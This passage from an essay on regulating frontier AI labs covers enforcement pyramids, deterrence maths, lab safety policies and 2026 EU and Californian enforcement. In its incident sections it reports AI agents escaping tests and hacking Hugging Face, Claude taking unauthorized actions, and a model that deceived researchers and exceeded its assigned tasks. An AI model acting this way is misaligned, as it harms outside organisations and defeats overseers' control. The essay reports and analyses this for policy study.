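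Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. A 2024 revision kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

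| | Earlier promise | Later wording | If the lab is unsure about its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards is medium or lower (2023) | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (2025) | The requirements stay in force |
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind (2023); do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards (2024) | Will delay if it clearly has the lead, or if every close competitor has strong safeguards (2026) | The promise to delay probably does not apply |

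The last column matters because labs will often be unsure about their rivals. OpenAI can relax its requirements only after confirming that a rival has behaved badly. Anthropic must delay only if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are behaving well, or clear evidence that it has no close competitors. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold and will have to use its judgement. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, keeps the appendix on competitors.

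Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but this did not prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted slowly and now cared more about growth and competitiveness. Third, the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

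These are real examples of inability, but they do not explain why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. That promise was meant for cases in which the safeguards were not ready, and a lab can pause even if its science is poor. Rivalry is a much better explanation. Firstpost reports that the company itself cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's argument is about more than its own profits. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This may be right, but any lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most labs probably think they are.

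The timing fits Downs and colleagues' warning about rules that are easy to follow. Anthropic introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. That same month, it narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that the main threat came from people misusing the model rather than stealing it. It then withdrew its promise to pause, which had not yet forced it to stop anything. Neither change would have counted as a breach, even though the second removed the most expensive duty.

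Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments by labs worthless. The latter view goes too far, because the new policy added reports every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, with outside review in some cases. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but every company has that freedom, so the clarification did not replace what the new policy had removed.

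Both labs' clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, even if a rival was careless. Anthropic lists the Seoul commitments among the voluntary commitments behind its practices.

### Signing the EU code

Two labs publicly objected to the EU code of practice. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which it supported. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation.

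Neither company broke the law, because the code is voluntary, and neither said it was unable to comply. More guidance would not have resolved Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty, because the code was itself guidance and Meta could afford as many lawyers as it needed to interpret it. He mainly objected that the rules required too much. Kagan and Scholz would have recognised both companies as political citizens and advised negotiation, although a company can also call a rule bad because it is expensive. Meta may have expected higher compliance costs than other companies, because at the time it gave away the weights of its leading models and could not control what people did with them afterwards.

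Google signed the whole code but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Signing did not guarantee easy cooperation. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The AI Office had no power to demand access until 2 August 2026, so any refusal before then broke no rule. The delay may have had innocent causes, though giving an evaluator access to a finished model requires no new science.

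### California's law and the fight over new ones

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

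OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which this one could not. If the wording really was unclear, the second premise of the willing-but-unable argument seems to apply. But OpenAI wrote the framework, so it could have clarified the wording before release, whereas a firm that misreads a government's rule can fairly ask for guidance. A law that lets labs write their own rules should probably not let them benefit from ambiguities in them.

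Lobbying shows which duties companies would rather not have, and labs have lobbied both for and against safety bills. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the later SB 53, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, while OpenAI asked the governor to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

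The labs also disagreed about whether states should regulate AI. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws. A few months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally backed a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

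Companies may lawfully lobby against a rule and then obey it, so none of this proves that a lab would cheat. Support for a rule doesn't prove much either. Anthropic supported SB 53, but that law mostly required what Anthropic already did and made its rivals do the same. Its support for SB 1047 is slightly better evidence, because that bill would have required more.

### Who learned what about the July 2026 incident

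In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that it had found an intrusion into its systems and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken in during an internal test, as ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026) reports. Hugging Face's chief executive said he had spent the previous 24 hours working with OpenAI and believed it had meant no harm.

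Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. He was speaking as a member of the Parliament, so OpenAI may still have told the AI Office privately.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a more serious accusation when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but then refused to give details. When the office issued subpoenas, OpenAI allegedly sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and no court has ruled on it.

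OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations. It said that it would keep working with Bonta's office and that every major lab had faced the same problem.

There may be no known way to guarantee that a capable agent never escapes a test, so OpenAI could claim it was unable to prevent some of the losses of control. Inability is a much weaker excuse for withholding information, since a lab needs no scientific advance to hand over records it already has. If Bonta's account is accurate, the most likely explanation is legal caution, because a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to hand over as little as possible. Such a company could publish a long technical report and still resist a subpoena.

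### When labs held back

Labs have also slowed their own work when no law required it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic, which had reported three incidents of its own in July, paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams temporarily stopped building new features. Some of the riskiest training was still on hold at the start of September.

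The pauses were expensive for companies that were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two labs that seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety, while neither slowed down enough to risk losing customers. Both used the pauses to install tools that monitor a model during training. OpenAI's tool alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the problem in that time.

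If the labs could build such tools in a few weeks, they could probably have built at least some of them earlier. The incidents may have taught them what to look for, so the delay may not have been entirely a choice. But training from a regulator would hardly have helped, since the labs already had the engineers and needed a reason to reassign them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

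On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI acted on an unfavorable result, the opposite of what happened with the suppressed weapons test described earlier.

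The cost of the decision is harder to judge. OpenAI already had new products to sell, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers would also have disliked a model that lied to them and used their software without permission. The case is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model whose faults would hurt its own customers, but weaker evidence that it will hold back one whose faults would mainly hurt other people.

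In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that he wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

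Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller estimate from his AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Using its own model, the group estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which it thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model to develop its successors, which may matter more. If Anthropic kept this up, Lifland expects the full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

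Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, so both could be right. A delay can shrink a company's lead considerably while hardly changing when the world first faces a dangerous model, because much of the research continues. A regulator should look at the lost lead to judge whether Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices. To judge whether the public is safer, it should consider the two or three days as well as any security and alignment improvements, omitted from the estimate, that Anthropic makes during the six weeks.

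Outsiders cannot easily confirm whether Anthropic gave anything up by pausing pretraining. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on a forum as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's and might be able to check.

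Restraint can also bring commercial benefits. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and finds that those companies soon take more interest in those practices. The same pressure from staff could have kept the lab honest in the earlier worked example. A lab might therefore accept a six-week delay partly for commercial reasons but refuse a six-month one, though the commercial motive does not make the delay insincere.

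Many people inside the labs seem to want more than their employers will do alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. A company that would comply if its rivals did would describe its position the same way, but endorsing a statement, like requesting regulation, requires very little of a company.

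### How the labs differ

The leading labs differ more in their attitude to law than in what they publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored within seven points of each other on the White House commitments, and Meta scored 67 per cent, well above the average. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI sought an alternative way to comply, and Meta refused to sign a code that its main American rivals accepted in full. If the AI Office had assumed that all of them were willing to comply, it would have been most wrong about Meta, which had objected publicly.

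Individual labs are also inconsistent. xAI signed the EU's safety chapter but was late with its own framework. OpenAI cancelled a model because of its test results and, if California is right, withheld information about other tests. In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, then in November it delayed training. The kind of duty explains this behavior better than the company does. All three have accepted duties to publish, sometimes late. OpenAI and Anthropic have held models back for weeks when they could choose when and for how long, but neither has kept an unconditional promise to stop for as long as safety requires.

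The best-documented delays come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused public incidents a few weeks or months earlier. Embarrassment may partly explain their restraint, and labs without an incident have had less occasion to show what they would do. Openness also distorts the comparison. We know that Anthropic once finished its tests three days late only because it published the fact, and a lab that didn't disclose such lapses would look more compliant.

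## When a threat to escalate is believable

Labs that have delayed models have mostly chosen the timing themselves. A legal duty takes that choice away, so a lab deciding whether to obey will also consider what the regulator would do if it didn't. The enforcement pyramid relies on this, since persuasion works on a reluctant firm mainly because harsher steps could follow. A firm that doubts the regulator will ever take those steps can hear the regulator out without changing its behavior.

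### What a lab expects to lose

Suppose again that a lab could skip the weapons test and release its model three weeks early. Let G be what it gains from the breach, F what it loses if the regulator imposes a sanction, and p the chance of that happening. A lab that cares only about money will comply if:

p × F ≥ G

If the lead is worth $500 million and the lab sees a 25 per cent chance of a sanction, F has to be at least $500 million ÷ 0.25, or $2 billion. Unlike the repeated game described earlier, this test leaves out the loss of the regulator's future cooperation, so it best suits a breach that the lab sees as a one-off, such as a release that could decide the race.

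The 25 per cent is the chance that the regulator finds the breach, decides to act on it, and then successfully defends the sanction in court. If each stage has a 63 per cent chance of success, the chance of all three is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25 per cent. So even a regulator that is more likely than not to succeed at each stage needs a penalty four times the gain. If it raised one of the three chances to 90 per cent, the necessary penalty would fall to $1.4 billion.

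Delay matters too, because the lab gains at once but may not pay the penalty until years later. The average industrial firm in Scholz's work valued a dollar due next year at 80 cents. At that rate, a three-year court case almost doubles the penalty needed to outweigh a $500 million gain.

| Chance of a sanction | Penalty needed if the lab pays at once | Penalty needed if it pays three years later |
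|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 80% | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |

F can include much more than a fine. In *The "Compliance" Trap*, Parker (2006) studied how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) dealt with cartels, in which rival firms secretly fix prices or share out customers. The ACCC opened settlement talks with the freight company TNT by suggesting A$23 million and agreed to A$6 million the same afternoon. Someone from the company's side told Parker that weekly newspaper stories may have been a bigger reason to settle than the legal costs, and that the managers' time had certainly cost more than the lawyers.

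For a lab, the largest extra loss could come from an order to take the model off the market. If the $500 million would build up evenly over a year and the order came after three months, the lab would lose the remaining $375 million, so the fine could be $1.625 billion instead of $2 billion. An order after a year would add nothing to the lab's loss.

### Five conditions

For a lab to believe a threat to escalate, the regulator must at least be able to detect violations and prove them. Baldwin and Black cite an official audit of English fisheries enforcement, which found that inspectors in some cases sent written warnings only if the evidence would probably stand up in court. Weak evidence can therefore keep a regulator from using the lower steps of the pyramid as well as the higher ones. An AI regulator could easily prove that a test report was missing. It would have much more trouble proving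 that a test was too weak, and it might never learn of a result that managers had suppressed.

The regulator also needs the legal power to escalate. A 2006 British government review found many areas where regulators had no severe sanction to back up their advice. That power has to cover the particular breach. A regulator that can fine a lab for failing to publish a safety framework may have no power to fine it for running a poor test.

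The loss, discounted for the chance of escaping it, must then exceed the gain, as in the $2 billion example. Scholz points out that the biggest credible threat determines how much an agency can get from every firm it bargains with, including cooperative firms it never punishes.

The fourth condition is that the regulator would rather act than back down when the time comes. Suppose the money, staff time and political trouble involved in a court fight amount to a burden of 6 units for an agency, and the fight would prevent 2 units of harm. If this were its only case, the agency would do better to give in, and a lab that knew this would ignore the threat. But suppose four other labs are watching, and if the agency backs down, each becomes 30 percentage points more likely to commit a breach that does 5 units of harm. Backing down would then add 6 units of expected harm, for a total of 8, so the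 agency will fight because the burden of fighting is only 6.

Legislators can make a threat more believable by writing the response into law instead of leaving it to officials. US law on bank deposits sets out which actions the regulator should take when a bank's capital falls to particular levels. A similar AI law could automatically bar a lab from releasing a model until it had filed a valid test result. This would be less flexible, because a sincere lab with a technical problem would have to wait just as long as one that was cheating.

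Finally, judges and politicians have to support the sanction. Baldwin and Black found that British courts often imposed fines too low to deter calculating offenders. Governments can also withdraw support without meaning to. In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office began using a version of the pyramid with small building firms and eventually assigned about 200 staff to it. Shover, Job and Carroll (2001), in *Organisational Capacity for Responsive Regulation*, report that the office cut the staff substantially after 20 months because it had to prepare for a new sales tax.

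Most of these conditions take years to establish. A regulator that assumes labs are willing to comply expects only to give advice, so it has little reason to hire litigators or collect evidence that would satisfy a judge. If it then discovered that a lab had been deceiving it, it could not make a believable threat.

### Fines that are too small or too large

In 1981 the legal scholar John Coffee described what scholars now call the deterrence trap, in which a fine large enough to deter a firm is larger than the firm can pay. Such a fine could bankrupt the firm and hurt employees and creditors who did nothing wrong.

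Parker found both sides of the trap in Australia. One cartel of fire-protection companies raised prices by 5 to 15 per cent for 15 years in an industry worth A$50 million a year. Its estimated profits were more than 50 times the penalties, yet many of its smaller members could not have paid the maximum penalties. In a cartel of electrical transformer manufacturers, profits were more than twice the penalties, even though the penalties set a record.

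The leading labs are so rich that a legal cap would probably limit fines before the labs' ability to pay did. If the law capped fines at $500 million and the breach was worth $500 million to a lab, a fine would deter the lab only if it was certain to be caught and punished. A regulator could raise the chance of a sanction or, as the ACCC did, pursue individuals, because a manager may fear a modest penalty or a public finding of guilt that the company would hardly notice.

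### A top step that nobody would use

Baldwin and Black describe sanctions so drastic that a regulator could never use them, such as taking away a major utility's licence. Customers would lose their electricity or water, so the company knows the regulator won't carry out the threat.

A large AI lab could be in a similar position if hospitals, banks and government departments had built their systems on its models. Suppose the regulator can fine the lab $200 million or shut it down, which would cost the lab $50 billion. Even a 2 per cent chance of closure gives an expected loss of $1 billion, twice the $500 million gain from the breach. But if the lab is sure that the regulator would never close it, the top of the pyramid is in effect the $200 million fine, which would not deter the lab even if it were certain to be fined.

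In the same example, a regulator with no penalty between a small fine and closure has to choose between one that is too weak and one that is far too harsh. Middle steps would let it use a penalty closer in size to the lab's gain, such as delaying the lab's next release or limiting who may use the current model until the test is complete. Scholz adds that middle steps limit the damage when one side mistakes the other's intentions. A lab that misses a deadline because its software failed can recover from a short delay and go back to cooperating, but if threatened with closure, it would probably turn to its lawyers instead.

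Other organisations can sometimes supply an enforcement step that the law lacks. In a version of the pyramid that Baldwin and Black discuss, a regulator that runs out of legal penalties can turn to a trade association or another private body. This could help with AI, but such bodies may not act when the regulator needs them to.

### Parker's compliance trap

Because its fines were small, the ACCC also publicised its cases, pursued individual managers, insisted that firms admit guilt and campaigned to make cartels a crime. In some ways this worked very well. Between 1997 and 2003 the ACCC settled most of its cartel cases and won the vast majority of those that went to court.

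But many businesses saw cartels as a technical offence and resented being treated as criminals. The head of a transformer company, who had cooperated from the day the ACCC contacted him, told Parker he had joined the cartel to keep his factories open and save jobs. Chief executives of some of Australia's largest companies criticised the agency publicly, and big businesses complained to ministers, including the prime minister. The government then reappointed the ACCC's chair, Allan Fels, for three years and eight months instead of the usual five years. It did not reappoint his deputy, who was known for vigorous enforcement, and left the post empty for three years.

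A regulator without political support for treating an offence as morally serious faces what Parker calls the compliance trap. If it treats the offence as serious anyway, it provokes a reaction that weakens the regulator. If it is lenient to avoid that reaction, it achieves little. If it falls back on formal court cases, firms treat the penalty as a business expense. Parker argues that no enforcement technique can get the regulator out of the trap, because the disagreement is about whether the offence matters.

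Her evidence comes from interviews about four cartel cases that ACCC staff considered among their greatest successes, so a regulator can apparently fall into the trap even when it is doing well. The link between the lobbying and the appointments is partly an inference. But a later survey, Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect* (2011), found that large firms' opinions of the ACCC were more favourable than the public criticism suggested, and that firms that had dealt with it directly had mostly come to think better of it. A few very large companies may have done most of the damage. This should not reassure an AI regulator, since it oversees only a few very large companies.

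The trap is a serious danger for duties to test AI models, since a skipped test usually has no visible victim. If nobody misuses the model, the lab can call the breach a paperwork violation. In *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, Gezelius (2019) argues that escalation is most likely to succeed when people support the content of a law, accept the authority of those who made it, and agree with how it assigns blame. Agreement about blame may be the hardest of these to secure for AI, because the worst harm would usually involve a stranger who misused the model. Political support would probably grow after a disaster, but that would be too late to serve the duty's purpose of preventing one.

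### Persuasion when the harm cannot be undone

Even a believable threat can come too late. Baldwin and Black note that climbing the pyramid step by step may not be feasible for potentially catastrophic risks, and that the regulator may have to start near the top. They also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that the regulator's response under the pyramid depends more on whether the firm cooperates than on how much harm it does. A cooperative lab that released a very dangerous model might therefore face a milder response than an uncooperative lab that filed a form late.

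In reply, the tax researcher Kristina Murphy argues that regulators should still begin with persuasion where possible, because people who think a regulator is fair are more likely to comply voluntarily. She studied Australian taxpayers, whose mistakes a tax office can usually correct later. Nobody could correct a dangerous model release that way, especially if others had copied the weights.

The two positions conflict less if the regulator separates stopping the danger from punishing the lab. It could forbid the release until the lab has a valid test result, and use the wait to persuade the lab and give it technical help. Officials would not have to accuse anyone of bad faith, because the rule would apply to every lab. The three-week delay would still set a racing lab back, so the lab might resent the rule. But a lab that truly could not finish its test would get the time and help it needed,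 and an unwilling lab would gain nothing by pretending to be unable.

### How well escalation has worked

Researchers have tested the pyramid less often than its influence would suggest. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) summarises a review that began with more than 1,000 articles citing Ayres and Braithwaite's book. Only 30 directly measured how well the book's approach worked, and these covered 24 separate cases. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended heavily on other factors, such as how officials applied it. Half of the favourable results were not quantified, and many of the studies took place within five years of the change they examined.

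Research on American workplaces suggests that the simple test of p × F needs correcting, because it treats a 10 per cent rise in the chance of a penalty as deterring firms as much as a 10 per cent rise in its size. Gray and Scholz, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, estimated that 10 per cent more inspections ending in a penalty would reduce accidents by 2 per cent, but found, as described earlier, that the size of the penalty made little difference. The fines were tiny, so the study doesn't show whether a lab would ignore one of $2 billion. It does suggest that a regulator with a limited budget should spend it on inspectors before lobbying for larger fines.

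Scholz also compared American jurisdictions' enforcement of workplace safety rules. In some, officials cooperated with firms and punished them less often but more intensively, while in others they relied on deterrence throughout. Injuries fell more in the cooperative jurisdictions. This seems to conflict with the finding that the size of a penalty hardly matters, but a heavy penalty may have more effect when firms know they will face it only if they don't cooperate. The cooperative jurisdictions may also have differed in other ways that made their workplaces safer.

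The most direct test of tit-for-tat comes from Australia. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) used a survey of how firms saw the ACCC's actions during investigations and how they responded. The questionnaire went to the 2,321 largest businesses the researchers could readily contact, and 999 replied. Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that the ACCC had practised tit-for-tat, although it was officially committed to the pyramid. Where it had, they found a small amount of evidence that firms changed their behaviour and none that they changed their attitudes. Restorative justice, which Braithwaite puts at the base of his revised pyramid, improved attitudes but did not change behaviour.

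It is therefore hard to tell whether tit-for-tat works poorly or regulators seldom try it. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, also notes that regulators have struggled to put gradual escalation into practice.

The same survey suggests that a regulator rarely gets the balance right. Of the 898 firms that Parker and Nielsen sorted by their opinion of the ACCC, 415 saw it as threatening, 312 as unthreatening, and only 171 (19 per cent) as both strong and fair. Firms in this last group had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better. But the firms were reporting on themselves, and their resources and management style probably mattered more than their opinion of the regulator.

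The strongest evidence for escalation comes from air pollution enforcement. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and higher fines until it fixes the problem. One Texas oil refinery entered this category after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak in 2011. Its fine for another minor release in 2012 was double the usual amount. It left the category in 2013 after two investments in pollution control.

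Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, compared this system with equal treatment. They used seven years of records, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of industrial plants, to estimate what inspections, fines and investments cost each plant, and then simulated how plants would behave under other rules. If regulators stopped escalating but collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent. To keep pollution at its present level without escalation, regulators would have to raise fines by 519 per cent.

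Escalation saves so much because the regulator does not know what each plant would have to spend to comply. It gives every plant a chance to fix the problem and keeps the heaviest fines for those that don't. The regulator can do this without deciding whether a plant was unable or unwilling to comply, which is encouraging for a regulator unsure about a lab's motives. Blundell and colleagues also found, in the 2018 version of the study, that making fines rise even more steeply would reduce pollution only slightly, so adding to a threat achieves little once it is severe enough to change most firms' behaviour.

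These figures come from a simulation in which regulators always carry out the policy they are given. A real agency might back down or lose political support. The plants, like the paper mills, could also learn from many small violations, but a lab might not get that chance.

### When the regulated firms are few and powerful

Most of this evidence comes from regulators who oversee hundreds or thousands of firms, whereas a frontier AI regulator might oversee five or ten. Gunningham thinks responsive regulation suits firms that officials visit often, but finds that deterrence works better on small firms than on large ones. Large labs may therefore respond well to the conversations at the base of the pyramid but poorly to the threats above them. Shover and colleagues similarly caution that policies that work on small firms may have quite different effects on large, well-resourced ones.

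When there are few firms, a regulator can watch each one more easily, and each case sets a stronger example. The ACCC's first two big cartel victories gave it what Parker, quoting Ayres and Braithwaite, calls an "image of invincibility", and most later offenders settled. But a defeat would be just as visible. If one of five labs beat the regulator in court, the other four would quickly learn which argument had worked.

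A lab would also be harder to replace than a garage. Drivers can go to another garage if New York revokes one's licence, but if a regulator shut down one of five labs, its customers would have to rebuild their products on a rival's model, and the remaining labs would face less competition. This makes the threat of a shutdown, at the top of the pyramid, less believable and the middle steps more important.

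A wealthy lab can spend money to make a sanction less likely. If it faced a $2 billion penalty, lawyers and lobbyists who cut the chance of a sanction from 25 to 20 per cent would save it $100 million on average, so it could sensibly spend almost that much on them. To restore deterrence, the regulator would have to raise the penalty to $2.5 billion. Each further percentage point would then be worth $25 million to the lab instead of $20 million, so a larger fine also gives the lab more reason to fight. The lab would gain much less from fighting a rule that automatically delays a release when a test is missing, as long as the rule leaves little to argue about.

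A lab can also appeal to national rivalry by arguing that any delay would help a foreign competitor. This makes it politically harder for the regulator to act, and it can work even when the lab has plainly broken the law. The argument may also be partly true, in which case the government has to weigh the safety benefit against a real loss. It is weakest for duties that hardly slow a lab down, such as handing over test results. For a long pause, the regulator would probably need ministers to agree in advance to accept the consequences.

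A lab's threat to move elsewhere, like a regulator's threat, is believable only if carrying it out would make sense for the one making it. If a lab earns $1 billion a year in a market, it would be foolish to leave over a duty that costs it $200 million a year, so officials can treat the threat as a bluff. A country where the lab earns $50 million a year has much more reason to worry. Like regulators, labs can also take smaller steps. A lab could release its new models several months late in a country whose rules it disliked, which would cost it much less than leaving and would annoy local businesses enough for them to complain to their government.

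Several regulators may also have authority over the same lab. Baldwin and Black warn that firms then receive confused messages about what each regulator wants. One agency might promise leniency to a lab that reports its own mistakes, and another might then use the report as evidence against it. Because there are so few labs, the agencies could at least agree on who would lead each case.

A new regulator could try to establish its reputation early by imposing a modest sanction for a clear breach, such as a missing report. It would probably win, and the other labs would notice. But Regulatory Frontlines warns that regulators who concentrate on escalation may choose easy cases and avoid hard ones. After a series of fines for late reports, labs would expect to be fined for late reports, but they still wouldn't know what the regulator would do if one of them skipped the weapons test before its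 most important launch of the year.

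## The sanctions regulators hold over AI labs

By early December 2026, apparently no regulator had fined a frontier developer under any of the new AI safety laws, but the European Commission was reportedly close to opening its first formal case. The Commission can use nearly every level of an enforcement pyramid but has used only the lowest ones. California, New York and Illinois have the lower levels and little near the top. The US federal government mostly asks labs to cooperate voluntarily, but in June 2026 it forced one lab to withdraw its two best models.

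### Europe's year without penalties

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. They applied immediately to models released after that date, while companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* told companies to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff until enforcement began.

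That first year was almost entirely capacity-building. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, calls the supervision "very cooperative". Labs explained how they assessed and reduced risks, and officials suggested improvements.

The AI Office still prefers this approach. In a statement about the office's new powers, the European Commission called these compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said the office would, if anything, intensify them after August 2026. The office may use its formal powers where dialogue is "not sufficient". Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start this way, and it goes beyond the capacity-building model because the office can stop helping. But the statement does not specify how long a dialogue can fail before the office ends it, so a lab cannot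 tell whether skipping one test would be enough.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers that have applied since 2 August 2026. Arranged as a pyramid, with the mildest step first, they look like this:

| Step | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Discuss how a lab tests for risks and reduces them | Regular since August 2025 |
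| Information request | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies in August, then OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint experts to do so | No compulsory evaluation announced |
| Binding commitments | Turn promises a lab offers into legal duties | None announced |
| Order | Make a lab carry out a duty or reduce a risk | None announced |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |
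| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit a model in the EU or take it off the market | None, though a spokesman has mentioned it |

The Commission lacks two sanctions that regulators use elsewhere. Its fines apply to companies, so it cannot pursue individual managers as the ACCC did in Australia. It also has no licence to suspend, because labs don't need approval before they release a model.

### How far the Commission has climbed

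The AI Office almost certainly first used its formal powers on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives for its first information requests. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them. The later date seems to come from the Commission's public statement on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 unnamed companies, which The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright.

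The letters went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, according to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Scholz recommended treating cooperative firms more gently because it gives the others a reason to cooperate. But this policy is open to Yeung's objection that a regulator following the pyramid pays more attention to a firm's cooperation than to the harm it does. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations, yet both companies may have been treated more mildly that August than companies with no known incident.

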